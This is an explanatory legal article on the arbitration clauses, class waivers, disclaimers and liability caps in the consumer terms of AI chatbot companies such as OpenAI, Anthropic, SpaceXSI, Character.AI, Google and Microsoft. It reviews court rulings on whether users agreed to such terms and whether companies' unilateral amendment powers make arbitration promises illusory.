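# Arbitration clauses, class waivers and liability limits in consumer AI terms: would courts enforce them when AI causes harm?

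## What consumer AI terms say about disputes and liability

Anyone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or a similar chatbot does so under a contract that the company writes and links to from the sign-up page. The user accepts it by opening an account or, under most companies' terms, just by using the product. Most of the contract covers routine matters such as billing, forbidden uses and who owns what the chatbot writes. A few paragraphs near the end cover where a user may bring a complaint, whether users may bring one together, and how much the company could have to pay.

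Companies do rely on these terms when someone blames a product for an injury. In September 2025, a mother testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that a product from Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, had caused her teenage son lasting harm. She said that after she sued, the company forced the family into arbitration, citing a contract that her son had supposedly signed at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100.

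### The clauses and what they do

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the clauses. A woman who pays $20 a month for a chatbot asks it whether she can take an over-the-counter painkiller with her blood thinner. The chatbot wrongly says the combination is safe, and she ends up in the hospital with internal bleeding and a $40,000 bill.

Her agreement with the company is a *contract of adhesion*, a standard contract that one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing in itself, since phone plans and airline tickets are also contracts of adhesion.

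If she wants to sue, a *forum clause* may require her to do so in particular courts. She might live in Maine and have to bring her case in San Francisco or Fort Worth. An *arbitration clause* takes the case out of the courts altogether. A private arbitrator hears both sides, without a jury, and makes a binding decision that a judge can overturn only on narrow grounds. The contract usually names an organization to run the process, and NAM, JAMS and the American Arbitration Association recur in AI terms.

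Suppose the same wrong answer reached 5,000 other subscribers, most of whom lost only a day's pay or the price of a doctor's visit. In a *class action*, one or a few of them sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. A lawyer who would never take one $150 claim may take 5,000 of them together. In a *class waiver*, the user gives up the right to bring or join such a suit. The waiver often sits in the same clause as arbitration. ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, counts clauses of this type on 113 of 325 platforms. Companies outside AI use class waivers too. Amazon put a bar on class actions back into its user agreement in August 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's New User Agreement Seeks to Curb Class-Action Suits* (2026).

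The remaining clauses concern money. In a *disclaimer*, the company says it makes no promises about quality, accuracy or safety, usually with the words "as is", so that the woman has no broken promise to complain about. A *liability cap* sets the most the company will pay, whatever the loss. A cap equal to a year of her subscription would be $240, or 0.6 percent of her hospital bill. Companies also tend to refuse to pay for "indirect" or "consequential" losses, meaning losses that follow from a failure of the service rather than the lost value of the service itself. A company would argue that her hospital bill is one of these.

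### Six companies compared

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for its chatbot Claude, date from 8 October 2025. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, took effect on 1 January 2026. Google's general US terms, which also cover the chatbot Gemini, took effect on 30 July 2026 (Google, 2026). The *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, for the chatbot Grok were revised on 27 October 2026.

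Microsoft's terms for its Copilot chatbot refer US users to the arbitration clause and class waiver in a general contract, the Microsoft Services Agreement (Microsoft, 2025). A new version of that agreement took effect on 30 September 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

The details of Character.AI's terms, and of parts of Google's and Microsoft's, come from the tracker ConductAtlas. Its quotations of clauses deserve more trust than its summaries. For example, its entry on Anthropic's consumer terms lists US users as subject to mandatory arbitration, a reading it labels as inferred from context, but Anthropic's own text contains no mandatory arbitration clause.

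| Company | Where a dispute goes | Class waiver | Opt-out from arbitration | Disclaimer | Liability cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Arbitration (NAM), or small claims court | Yes | Within 30 days, by online form | "As is"; output no substitute for professional advice | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| SpaceXSI | Courts in two Texas counties; arbitration as fallback | Yes | None | "As is"; output not professional advice | Amount paid or $100, whichever is greater; no cap for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
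| Character.AI, from ConductAtlas | Arbitration (JAMS), or small claims court | Yes | Within 30 days, by email | Chatbot is no professional; treat output as fiction | Amount paid or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic | Courts in San Francisco | None | No arbitration clause | "As is"; check output independently | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Google | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | None known | No arbitration clause known | "As is" | $200 |
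| Microsoft | Arbitration, for US residents | Yes | None known | No warranty; "for entertainment purposes only" | The service fee, or $10 if the service is free |

The terms differ most on arbitration. Under OpenAI's terms, the woman with the hospital bill would first send the company a notice through an online form. The two sides then have 60 days to settle, while the legal deadline for her claim is paused, and either side can require a settlement conference. If they don't settle, she can file with NAM. A single arbitrator, who must be a retired judge or a lawyer licensed in California, hears the case, by video if possible. San Francisco courts decide a few matters, mainly whether the arbitration terms are enforceable and whether the class waiver is valid. The terms also include rules for deciding large numbers of similar claims in batches and for what happens if a court strikes down part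 of the clause.

She could have avoided all this by opting out, but only within 30 days of opening her account. Few people have a dispute with a chatbot company by then, or any reason to look for the form. The window reopens when OpenAI changes its arbitration terms, but a user who rejects an update is still bound by the last arbitration terms she accepted. It is also unclear whether opting out removes the class waiver. OpenAI offers an opt-out "of arbitration", and the class waiver is under a separate heading, so the company could argue that a user who opts out may sue in court only individually, not as part of a class.

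Character.AI's dispute terms are similar to OpenAI's. The clause ConductAtlas quotes sends "any and all disputes" except small claims to arbitration by JAMS, and users give up jury trials and class actions. Before filing, a user must send notice by certified mail and negotiate for 60 days. Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), an automated assessment of Character.AI's terms, also lists a one-year limit on bringing claims. In the Microsoft clause ConductAtlas quotes, US residents agree to go to a neutral arbitrator and not to sue in court.

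SpaceXSI's terms send all disputes to the federal or state courts of Tarrant County or Wichita County, Texas, under Texas law. Arbitration applies only if a court finds that forum clause unenforceable, and its rules are stricter than anything in OpenAI's terms. The arbitrator must be a retired federal judge, and the hearing takes place in Tarrant County. Proceedings are confidential, each side normally pays its own costs, and the arbitrator may not order the company to stop doing anything. A user who defeats the forum clause could therefore end up worse off than if it had been enforced.

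The class waiver applies in either setting and also covers suits against affiliates such as X, the social network. SpaceXSI also shortens deadlines to one year for federal claims and two years and a day for state-law claims. People who use Grok inside X fall under X's terms instead.

Anthropic and Google have courts, rather than arbitrators, decide disputes. Anthropic requires users to sue in San Francisco, under California law, and to waive any claims under the laws of other places, but its terms do not stop them from suing on behalf of others. Google's clause, as ConductAtlas quotes it, sends disputes "exclusively" to the courts of Santa Clara County. Either forum would be far away for a user in Maine.

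The companies differ less in their disclaimers. Nearly all tell users not to do what the woman in the example did. OpenAI's users agree to rely on output at their "sole risk". Anthropic warns that an answer may be materially wrong even when it looks accurate because it is detailed. SpaceXSI goes furthest by disclaiming liability for "personal injury or property damage, of any nature whatsoever" that results from using its service.

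Character.AI disclaims any professional status for its chatbot and, according to ConductAtlas' summary, tells users to treat everything it produces as fiction. Google appears to have moved in the same direction. In April 2026, ConductAtlas recorded that Google had dropped a commitment to provide its services with "reasonable skill and care" in favor of "as is" wording. Microsoft's statement that Copilot is "for entertainment purposes only" is the hardest to reconcile with how people use such a product. The company has conceded that the wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*.

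Several companies have extended these paragraphs to cover AI that takes actions as well as answering questions. A chatbot that can browse, send messages or move files could do damage without giving any advice. Anthropic makes the user responsible for all actions that Claude takes on her behalf, and Microsoft makes her "solely responsible" for Copilot's actions. SpaceXSI's terms mention dealings with financial institutions and make the user bear the resulting costs.

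Some terms also include an indemnity, which few consumers would expect. It is a promise to cover the company's losses if somebody else makes a claim against it. Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceXSI ask this of ordinary users, while OpenAI asks it only of businesses and organizations. If the woman had passed the chatbot's answer on to her father, and he had fallen ill and sued the company that made it, that company could try to recover its losses from her under the terms of three of the six companies.

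The caps are all small, but they differ. If she had paid $20 a month for exactly a year before the bad answer, OpenAI's cap would be $240 and Anthropic's $120. SpaceXSI and Character.AI count everything she has paid, so theirs would also be $240. For a user of a free version, all four caps would be $100. Google's cap is $200, but that figure is less certain than the others because it comes from a summary by ConductAtlas rather than a quotation. Microsoft's is the lowest, at $10 for a free service in the text that ConductAtlas captured in April 2026.

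The wording of a liability cap matters as much as its amount. OpenAI caps its liability "under these Terms", which leaves some room to argue that the cap does not cover negligence claims. Anthropic and SpaceXSI address this by naming negligence in their caps. SpaceXSI also makes an exception for gross negligence and willful misconduct, which the OpenAI and Anthropic caps do not. All three companies state that their limits apply only as far as the law permits, and that some places do not permit them.

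The terms described above are for users in the United States. OpenAI has separate terms for Europe. SpaceXSI sends European consumers to Irish courts and says it does not limit its liability where that would be unlawful.

### A class action over Claude's usage limits

A case against Anthropic suggests why the missing class waiver matters. Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith subscribed to Claude Max, which cost $100 or $200 a month depending on the tier. Anthropic advertised the tiers as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan, which cost $17 to $20. Kahn and Smith say they got much less, and are suing in the federal court for northern California on behalf of themselves and other Max subscribers.

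The dispute is about whether to measure usage per session or per week. Max subscribers get five or 20 times as much use as Pro subscribers in each five-hour session, but every plan also has a weekly limit, which does not rise in the same proportion. The plaintiffs calculated that, for one Claude model, the $100 plan gives 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage and the $200 plan gives six times. On those figures, a subscriber to the $200 plan gets 30 percent of the advertised multiple of 20 over a week.

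Anthropic asked the court to dismiss every claim, arguing that its advertising would not deceive a reasonable consumer because it discloses that the plans have session and weekly limits. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse rejected that argument on 6 November 2026. In the ruling, available on Justia as *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, he reasoned that monthly subscribers would plausibly expect five or 20 times the usage per month. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the explanation that the multiples apply per session was "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages.

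According to Constantin, the claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation can proceed, as can Smith's claim under a California consumer law. Kahn's claim under the same law failed because he had not shown that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. Tse also dismissed claims under California's unfair business practices and false advertising statutes, and rejected the argument that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits in the middle of a billing period. The plaintiffs may amend the claims that failed.

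The class is still only proposed, and the ruling does not decide whether the advertising was misleading. If Kahn and Smith had made the same complaint about a ChatGPT subscription and had missed the 30-day opt-out window, OpenAI could have asked the court to send each of them to arbitration individually, over a sum that hardly justifies hiring a lawyer.

Their complaint also suits a class action, because each person's loss is modest and similar to the others'. The woman with the $40,000 bill would probably sue by herself whatever the contract said, because her injury depends on her own medical history. The arbitration clause and the cap therefore matter more to her than the class waiver.

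### The legal questions

Whether a court would hold her to any of these clauses depends on several separate questions of law, and a clause can survive one and fail another:

- Did she agree to the terms at all, given how the sign-up screen presented them?
- Did the company make a real promise in return, if it can rewrite the terms whenever it likes?
- Is the clause so unfair, between parties of such unequal strength, that a court should refuse to enforce it?
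- Does federal law on arbitration protect the clause from state rules that would otherwise defeat it?
- Whom does the clause bind? She accepted it, but her father, who took the same painkiller on her word, did not.
- Has a legislature banned the clause outright?

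## Whether the user agreed to the terms at all

A court has to decide whether the user agreed to the terms before it can consider whether a clause is fair, because unfairness is a reason for refusing to enforce a contract that already exists. If the woman with the $40,000 hospital bill never agreed to the chatbot company's terms, she isn't bound by the arbitration clause, or by the class waiver and liability cap in the same document. She could hardly sue the company for breaking terms she denies accepting, but that matters little in an injury case, since a negligence claim doesn't need a contract.

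The Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), a 1925 US statute, makes arbitration agreements enforceable except on grounds that apply to any contract. It helps a company only if an agreement exists, which the company must prove under state contract law. The main rulings on chatbots so far apply California law and come from federal trial courts that follow the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states.

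### Sign-in wraps and the California test

Judges classify online contracts by what the user does to accept them. The Ninth Circuit, in *Keebaugh v. Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc.* (2024), described four types:

- **Browsewrap:** the user supposedly accepts the terms just by visiting the site. Courts consistently refuse to enforce these.
- **Sign-in wrap:** a screen says that by signing up the user accepts linked terms, with no box to tick.
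- **Clickwrap:** the user has to tick a box or press a button that says "I agree". Courts routinely enforce these.
- **Scrollwrap:** the user has to scroll through the whole text before pressing "I agree". This gives the strongest notice.

Grok and ChatGPT both use sign-in wraps, which produce the least predictable results in court. A user who admits having seen the terms has little basis for denying that they agreed. For other users, the Ninth Circuit requires that the screen give "reasonably conspicuous notice" of the terms and that the user then do something that plainly shows assent.

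Judges deciding whether a user had notice of the terms look at the size and color of the text, how far it is from the button, and whether the link looks like a link. They also consider the type of transaction. Someone who opens an account or enters a credit card number should expect terms and look for them.

For a click to count as assent, the screen has to state which act means acceptance, and that wording has to match the button. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the notice began "By signing up you agree", but the button read "Continue". The Ninth Circuit held that pressing it did not show assent.

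The same court applied both parts in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025). Several customers said that paying JustAnswer $1 to $5 to ask an expert a question had also enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. The company had changed its payment page over time, so the judges examined each version and found that all of them failed. Two versions put the notice in small type away from the button. Others put a sentence beginning "I agree" beside a box that JustAnswer had already ticked, without telling customers what action would count as agreeing. The court gave "By chatting" as an example of the missing phrase, which chatbot companies could use.

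Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote that opinion, also wrote a separate one criticizing the rule he had applied. He argued that ordinary contract law requires no set words and lets a court infer assent from what a reasonable person would take someone's conduct to mean. He preferred the approach of the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, which has accepted an "I agree" notice without the words "By clicking". But the Ninth Circuit (2026) still applied the two-part test on 31 August 2026, when it partly upheld and partly reversed a lower court's refusal to send customers of the alarm company SimpliSafe to arbitration.

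### Two rulings on Grok's sign-up page

Grok's maker was still called xAI when the two users in these cases signed up. Austin Skaggs, a California user, sued in May 2026, alleging that the company had disclosed private Grok queries to third parties. He wanted to represent everyone in the United States who had entered queries on Grok.com. xAI asked the federal court in San Jose to transfer the case to northern Texas under its forum clause. Skaggs argued only that he had never had notice of the clause, not that it was unfair.

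The marketing news site PPC Land describes the sign-up page. It had a black background, with "Create your account" in large white letters and four buttons below it for signing up with X, email, Apple or Google. Next came the line "Already have an account? Sign in", followed by empty space. At the very bottom was a notice in gray text that by continuing, users agreed to xAI's terms and privacy policy. The links were white and underlined.

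Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused the transfer on 13 August 2026. xAI had called the notice a prominent banner directly beneath every sign-up button. Freeman answered that once a user picks one button, the other three no longer matter to him. Even a user who picked the lowest button would next see a line meant for people who already had accounts, and would probably stop reading there. She also thought the links were too faint, because white barely stands out from light gray and the page's heading was also white but wasn't a link.

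xAI's fallback argument was that Skaggs had agreed again every time he used the chat screen, where a notice read "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy". Skaggs called this a browsewrap. Freeman disagreed, because a visitor who sends no message agrees to nothing, but she found the notice no easier to see. The message box was in the top third of the page and the notice at the bottom, and this time the links had no underlining.

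In passages that the law professor Eric Goldman quotes in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, Freeman agreed with the company that Skaggs should have expected some terms, because he opened an account when Grok didn't require one and then used it repeatedly for sensitive questions. But expecting terms did not make up for a notice he was unlikely to see.

In the second case, Devin Rose opened a free Grok account on 11 March 2025 and in July paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026), he says that it wasn't clear the subscription would renew, that he couldn't cancel it, and that xAI charged him $30 in each of the next three months. xAI asked the court to send all his claims to arbitration. The clause it relied on let users opt out within 30 days of opening an account, which Grok's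 current terms do not.

Judge Noël Wise refused on 22 October 2026, adopting Freeman's analysis of what she called an identical page. Rose had chosen "Sign up with email", the second of four buttons. Wise wrote that the rest of the text then "became superfluous" and Rose "had no reason to continue reading" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*). xAI argued that the page was so uncluttered that a reasonable user would notice the whole column. Wise accepted that a bare page can draw attention to a notice, but said that the cases xAI cited also required users to acknowledge the terms explicitly.

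Goldman points out another possible defect, which Wise did not discuss. The notice read "By continuing", but the buttons read "Sign up with". ClassPass lost over much the same mismatch.

Both cases therefore stay in California courts as proposed class actions, and neither judge has ruled on whether xAI did anything wrong. xAI can appeal the arbitration ruling immediately, as JustAnswer and Warner Bros. did in their cases.

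### ChatGPT's notice

A sentence at the bottom of ChatGPT's home page, similar to Grok's, reads "By messaging ChatGPT, an AI chatbot, you agree to our Terms". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit argues in *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* that users could send a message without reading this sentence, so in practice it gives no more notice than a browsewrap.

That probably goes too far. Freeman treated almost the same words on Grok's chat screen as a sign-in wrap. The wording should also pass the assent part of the test, since it describes the act users perform and closely resembles the Ninth Circuit's own "By chatting".

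The weak point of OpenAI's notice is its visibility. OpenAI underlines the word "Terms", which xAI did not do on its chat screen, but the notice's distance from the message box could still matter. Wise remarked that someone at a computer has a larger area to search than someone on a phone. A court could plausibly find the same notice adequate on a phone but too far from the message box on a desktop monitor.

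People who use ChatGPT without an account, perhaps to ask a single question, have a better argument than Skaggs, whose decision to open an account counted against him. A 2025 ruling, *Cody v. Jill Acquisition*, supports them. A clothing retailer had put the notice of its terms below the "Place Order" button on its website, a position other courts have accepted. But the customer had checked out as a guest, and the judge reasoned that guests are less likely to expect a continuing relationship (Proskauer, *Why a Transaction's Context Matters*, 2025). In a 2026 case against Harbor Freight, the court likewise held that merely browsing a website doesn't put a visitor on heightened notice of terms (Goldman, *When You Reject Cookies, You Might Be Agreeing to Arbitration*).

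Phone apps may be different. In *Keebaugh* the Ninth Circuit held that people who download a game expect to keep using it, and so should expect terms, even if they never open an account.

OpenAI's 30-day opt-out also suits guests badly, because the period starts when a user opens an account and a guest never opens one. If the notice does bind a guest, she has agreed to arbitrate from her first message and has no obvious way to opt out, at least until OpenAI next changes its arbitration terms. This is more an argument about fairness than about agreement, but it suggests that OpenAI wrote the clause with account holders in mind.

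The woman with the hospital bill has a weaker argument than a guest that she never agreed to the terms. She pays for an account, so a court would expect her to look for terms. OpenAI could also rely on any notice on its sign-up and payment screens. If she had used the opt-out form, it would be hard for her to deny having seen the terms.

### The May 2026 privacy suit

A court may soon have to consider how visible OpenAI's terms are. On 5 May 2026, Saje Lim sued OpenAI in northern California, alleging that tracking code on the ChatGPT website passed users' queries to Meta and Google (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google*, 2026). Lim dropped the case on 13 May, according to *ChatGPT, Adtech, and the Legal Meaning of a Private Query*, by the blogger p4sc4l. The same day, another user, Amargo Couture, filed a similar complaint in southern California.

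Couture wants to represent all US residents who entered queries on ChatGPT.com, not just account holders, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*. Frankfurt Kurnit put the potential damages in Lim's similar suit at $5,000 per violation, with millions of people in the class. If those people agreed to OpenAI's terms, they agreed to bring their claims individually, in arbitration.

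So far, though, OpenAI does not seem to have asked for arbitration. In July it asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the case, arguing that Couture had accepted its privacy policy by creating an account and entering prompts, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026). Couture amended her complaint, and on 19 August OpenAI moved to dismiss the new version, adding that she had also consented to its terms of use, as quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Huff tentatively set a hearing for 2 November, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). There appears to be no ruling yet.

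The consent defense works only if Couture had notice of the terms or the policy, so Huff may have to address how OpenAI presented them. But she could rule on whether Couture consented to data sharing without deciding whether Couture agreed to arbitrate. Waiting to demand arbitration is also risky for OpenAI, because a company can lose that right by asking a court to decide the merits first.

Huff seems to have applied the California test before, in *Sanchez v. Maggy London International Ltd*, a Southern District of California case with her initial in its number. In November 2025, the court refused to make an online shopper arbitrate. The link to the terms was easy to see, but the page lacked an adequate prompt to go with it, according to Kilpatrick's *California Federal Court Denies Motion to Compel Arbitration* (2025). ChatGPT's "By messaging" is such a prompt, so the reasoning in *Sanchez*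 wouldn't help Couture much.

### Similar screens that courts have enforced

Companies often win these disputes. In *Keebaugh*, the mobile game *Game of Thrones: Conquest* had a line directly beneath its "Play" button saying that players who tapped the button agreed to the terms, with white borders marking out the links. The Ninth Circuit held that this bound the adult players and left the trial court to decide whether the one minor was bound. In a 2026 case against the property website Redfin, the judge enforced terms linked in bold blue under a "Continue" button, according to the National Law Review. The judge also held that Redfin didn't need to produce click logs to prove the user had signed up.

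In both cases the notice was next to the button, so they are fairly easy to reconcile with the Grok rulings. Other cases are harder to reconcile. The weight-loss app Noom had a sign-up page much like Grok's, with Apple and Facebook buttons and a gray notice at the bottom. In *LWA v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2025), a judge of the Northern District of California, the court that decided *Skaggs* and *Rose*, ordered arbitration. The same court also ordered arbitration in *Kroskey v. Elevate Labs LLC* (2025), where the whole notice, including the links, was gray.

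Wise's distinction also doesn't fit *Keebaugh* well. She wrote that users in the cases xAI cited had to acknowledge the terms explicitly, but one of those cases was *Keebaugh*, where players only had to tap "Play". Goldman, too, thinks those precedents are less decisive than Wise suggested.

The outcome also depends on where the case is heard. A week before *Rose*, a federal court in New York enforced X's forum clause against a man representing himself. X had put a blue, underlined link to its terms near the "Create My Account" button, and the man had later clicked "Got It" on a pop-up about new terms. Goldman doubts that X would have won so easily against a competent lawyer. He told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" on whether updates bind existing users.

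The Ninth Circuit says that it has no checklist for web designers and that "even minor differences" can decide a case, so outcomes are hard to predict. Based on the rulings so far, someone who signed up for Grok through the page in *Skaggs* and sues in California has a good chance of avoiding the terms. A ChatGPT account holder's case could go either way.

### What a tick box would change

A company can easily avoid this problem by requiring users to tick a box accepting its terms. The Ninth Circuit noted in *Godun* that if JustAnswer had made its customers tick the box themselves, the result would have been a clickwrap and presumptively enforceable. Rob Freund, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, made the same point about Grok, saying that a mandatory checkbox would have avoided any argument about fonts and spacing. Companies hold back mainly because an extra step at sign-up may drive customers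 away.

A user who ticks the box accepts the terms as written, including the $100 cap and the choice of Tarrant County courts, whether or not she opened the link. The company needs a new acceptance to bind people who joined through the old page.

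## Terms the company can change alone: Harris v Blockbuster

In 2009 a Texas court refused to enforce the arbitration clause in the terms of Blockbuster, the video rental chain, even though customers had to tick a box accepting those terms before they could join its online service. The court refused because another paragraph let Blockbuster change the contract whenever it liked. OpenAI and X also reserve the right to change their terms, though on different conditions.

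### Illusory promises and unfair ones

Each side of a contract has to give or promise something of value, which lawyers call consideration. An *illusory promise* binds no one, because its maker can change or drop it at will. The law firm WilmerHale gives the classic example in *Blockbuster 'Illusory' Contract Re-Ignites Concerns over Enforceability of Online User Agreements*. A buyer who agrees to pay a set price for any goods he orders next month has promised nothing, because he may order nothing.

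Whether terms are unfair is a separate question from whether they are illusory. Suppose a chatbot company agrees to arbitrate every dispute, but only in Fort Worth and with each side paying its own costs. That is hard on a user in Maine, but the company's promise is real because it has to arbitrate too. A more generous offer, to arbitrate in the user's home town and pay all the fees, is illusory if the company can withdraw it at any time, even after she has filed a claim.

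### The Beacon lawsuit

Facebook launched an advertising program called Beacon in November 2007. When someone rented a film from Blockbuster Online, Beacon sent the title to Facebook, which showed it to the customer's friends. In 2008 Cathryn Harris brought a class action against Blockbuster under the federal Video Privacy Protection Act. The Act bars video rental companies from disclosing a customer's rentals without the customer's written consent and sets damages at $2,500 per violation.

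Blockbuster asked the court to order individual arbitration. Its terms required arbitration for all disputes and barred class actions. A clause under a separate heading allowed Blockbuster to modify the terms "at any time, and at its sole discretion", and "with or without notice". Changes took effect as soon as Blockbuster posted them. Customers were supposed to check the page from time to time and stop using the site if they disliked the changes.

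In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc.*, decided in the Northern District of Texas on 15 April 2009, Judge Barbara Lynn held that the arbitration clause was illusory under Texas law because nothing in the terms stopped Blockbuster from changing it after a dispute had begun. Blockbuster could hold a customer to arbitration but post a new version of the clause whenever arbitration no longer suited the company.

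Lynn relied on *Morrison v. Amway Corp* (2008), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas. Amway sells household products through distributors, who had agreed to follow its rules "as they are amended and published from time to time". Some of them sued for racketeering and defamation. A judge sent them to arbitration, and they appealed the judgment that confirmed the arbitrator's award. The Fifth Circuit found the arbitration clause illusory because Amway could publish an amendment and apply it to disputes that had already arisen.

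Amway had tried to apply its arbitration clause to events that happened before the clause existed, and Blockbuster had not. Lynn thought this difference did not matter, because the power to change the rules at any time made the promise illusory, even if the company had never used it.

The other difference is harder to dismiss. Amway's arbitration agreement stood alone, so it needed its own consideration. Blockbuster's was part of a larger contract, and Lynn accepted that in Texas the benefits of the larger contract can count as consideration. She answered that Harris was challenging only the arbitration clause, so a court rather than an arbitrator should hear the challenge. That doesn't explain why access to a film rental service wasn't enough to support the customers' promise to arbitrate.

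### What Harris left open

Lawyers and campaigners often cite the case for more than it decided. The plaintiffs also argued that the arbitration clause was unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce against a weaker party, but Lynn wrote that she did not rule on that argument. She also did not hold that class waivers are unfair. The suit stayed in court as a proposed class action because she had denied Blockbuster's request for individual arbitration.

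WilmerHale describes the ruling as making only Blockbuster's arbitration clause unenforceable, though the firm adds that the same logic could reach the rest of the agreement. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, less accurately describes the ruling in its case page, *Harris v. Blockbuster*, as making the terms as a whole unenforceable. Goldman (2009), in *Stop Saying "We Can Amend This Agreement Whenever We Want"!*, shared WilmerHale's concern about the other terms. He called Blockbuster's wording "industry-standard" and warned that courts might next refuse to enforce disclaimers and liability caps.

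The Fifth Circuit never reviewed the decision because Blockbuster withdrew its appeal in February 2010 after a settlement. Blockbuster's *Appellants Brief* had argued that the question belonged to the arbitrator and that Lynn had misread *Morrison*. *Harris* therefore remains one trial judge's opinion and does not bind other judges.

### Notice and savings clauses

The Texas Supreme Court had approved a way to fix this problem seven years before *Harris*. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), it enforced an employer's arbitration program even though the employer could amend or end it, because two provisions limited that power. No amendment applied to a dispute that Halliburton already knew about. To end the program, Halliburton had to give 10 days' notice, and disputes that had already arisen still went to arbitration. Lawyers call such a provision a *savings clause*. It restricts a company little,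 since the company can still change the rules for future disputes.

Many companies give notice of changes but don't exempt existing disputes from them. In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), the Fifth Circuit found this inadequate under Texas law. John Carey, a former sales representative for the gym chain, brought a class action over unpaid overtime. The employee handbook required arbitration, and the company could revise the handbook by official written notice. The company argued that a revision didn't bind employees until they had received notice and accepted the change by staying in the job.

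The judges replied that notice and acceptance are necessary but not sufficient. Even with 10 days' notice, an employer could abandon an arbitration already in progress unless the contract prevented it. The handbook did not mention existing disputes, and the judges interpreted that omission against the company, as allowing retroactive changes. They wrote that the arrangement held employees to arbitration while the company kept "its own escape hatch".

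It is less clear whether 30 days' notice would be enough. The plaintiffs conceded that it would be in *Torres v. S.G.E. Management* (2010), an unpublished Fifth Circuit opinion that Lynn wrote while sitting temporarily on that court. The Texas Supreme Court relied on a 30-day window in a 2005 case about pharmacies, but that contract also preserved obligations that arose before it ended. After *Carey*, a company in Texas would be unwise to rely on the waiting period alone.

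### Johnson v. Continental Finance

Courts outside Texas have applied the idea too. In the Fourth Circuit's *Johnson v. Continental Finance Company* (2025), two Maryland women accused Continental, which markets credit cards to people with poor credit, of charging interest far above the state's limits. The card agreement let Continental change any term "in our sole discretion", with whatever notice the law required.

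By two votes to one, the court held that this made the arbitration agreement illusory under Maryland law. Continental's promise to give notice added nothing because the law already required notice, and Continental hadn't promised to give it in advance. The company had shown the danger in 2022, when it removed a term requiring it to advance the filing fees for arbitration and gave "notice" by posting the new agreement on its website.

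Continental's contract also had a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator rather than a court decide whether the arbitration clause is valid or applies. The majority refused to apply it because a court must first establish that the parties made a contract. For the same reason, the majority disregarded the clauses choosing Utah and Missouri law.

This could help some ChatGPT users. OpenAI chose California law for its terms, and California courts tend to uphold broad amendment clauses by reading a duty of good faith into them. But a Marylander who argued that OpenAI's promise to arbitrate is illusory could ask a federal court to apply Maryland law to that question. A Texan could try the same with Texas law, since *Johnson* quotes a 2020 Fifth Circuit decision that also sets aside choice-of-law clauses when the contract's existence is in doubt.

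Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented, arguing that the clause was standard in the credit card industry and consistent with ordinary contract law. On his reading, a change bound a cardholder only if she received notice and kept using the card, and she could close her account instead. The majority answered that the right to close the account was also a term that Continental could change.

Judge James Wynn, who joined the majority, wrote separately that only the arbitration agreement had failed. In Maryland, an arbitration clause needs its own exchange of promises, so the rest of the card agreement could still be a valid contract. If he is right, *Johnson* would let the woman with the $40,000 hospital bill sue in court, but it would not remove the liability cap from her contract.

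The Fourth Circuit reached the same result for another credit card contract in *Bailey v. Mercury Financial* (2025), decided the same day as *Johnson*, and it relied on *Johnson* in *Ford v. Genesis Financial Solutions* in May 2025. But the *Johnson* majority stressed that it was applying Maryland law and that other states could reject the approach.

### Courts that reject the argument

Two appeals courts, both applying Texas law, have disagreed about the same company's contract. Ignite, the marketing arm of a Texas electricity retailer, recruited people to sell its services. It could amend its agreement with them immediately by giving notice. In October 2010, *Torres* held that Ignite's arbitration clause was illusory. Five weeks later, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama, enforced the clause in *Betts v. SGE Management* (2010).

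The Eleventh Circuit agreed that Ignite's promise to arbitrate was illusory. But Ignite had also promised training and a chance to earn money, which was enough to support everything the recruit promised in return, including arbitration. Lynn left this good argument unanswered in *Harris*. On this view, a ChatGPT subscriber's promise to arbitrate is part of a real exchange because she gets ChatGPT for her $20 a month, no matter how freely OpenAI can change its side of the arbitration clause.

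Other courts leave this argument to the arbitrator. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and its neighbors, ruled in 2016 that calling a promise illusory challenges the whole contract, so the arbitrator must decide it. This matters less for OpenAI's users, because the company's terms reserve disputes about enforceability for the San Francisco courts.

### OpenAI's clause beside Blockbuster's

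| | Blockbuster, 2009 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | "With or without notice" | At least 30 days, by email or in the product, if the change materially harms the user; otherwise none promised |
| When changes take effect | On posting | After the notice period; on posting for all other changes |
| Disputes that have already arisen | No exemption | No exemption; arbitration covers claims "regardless of when the claim arose" |
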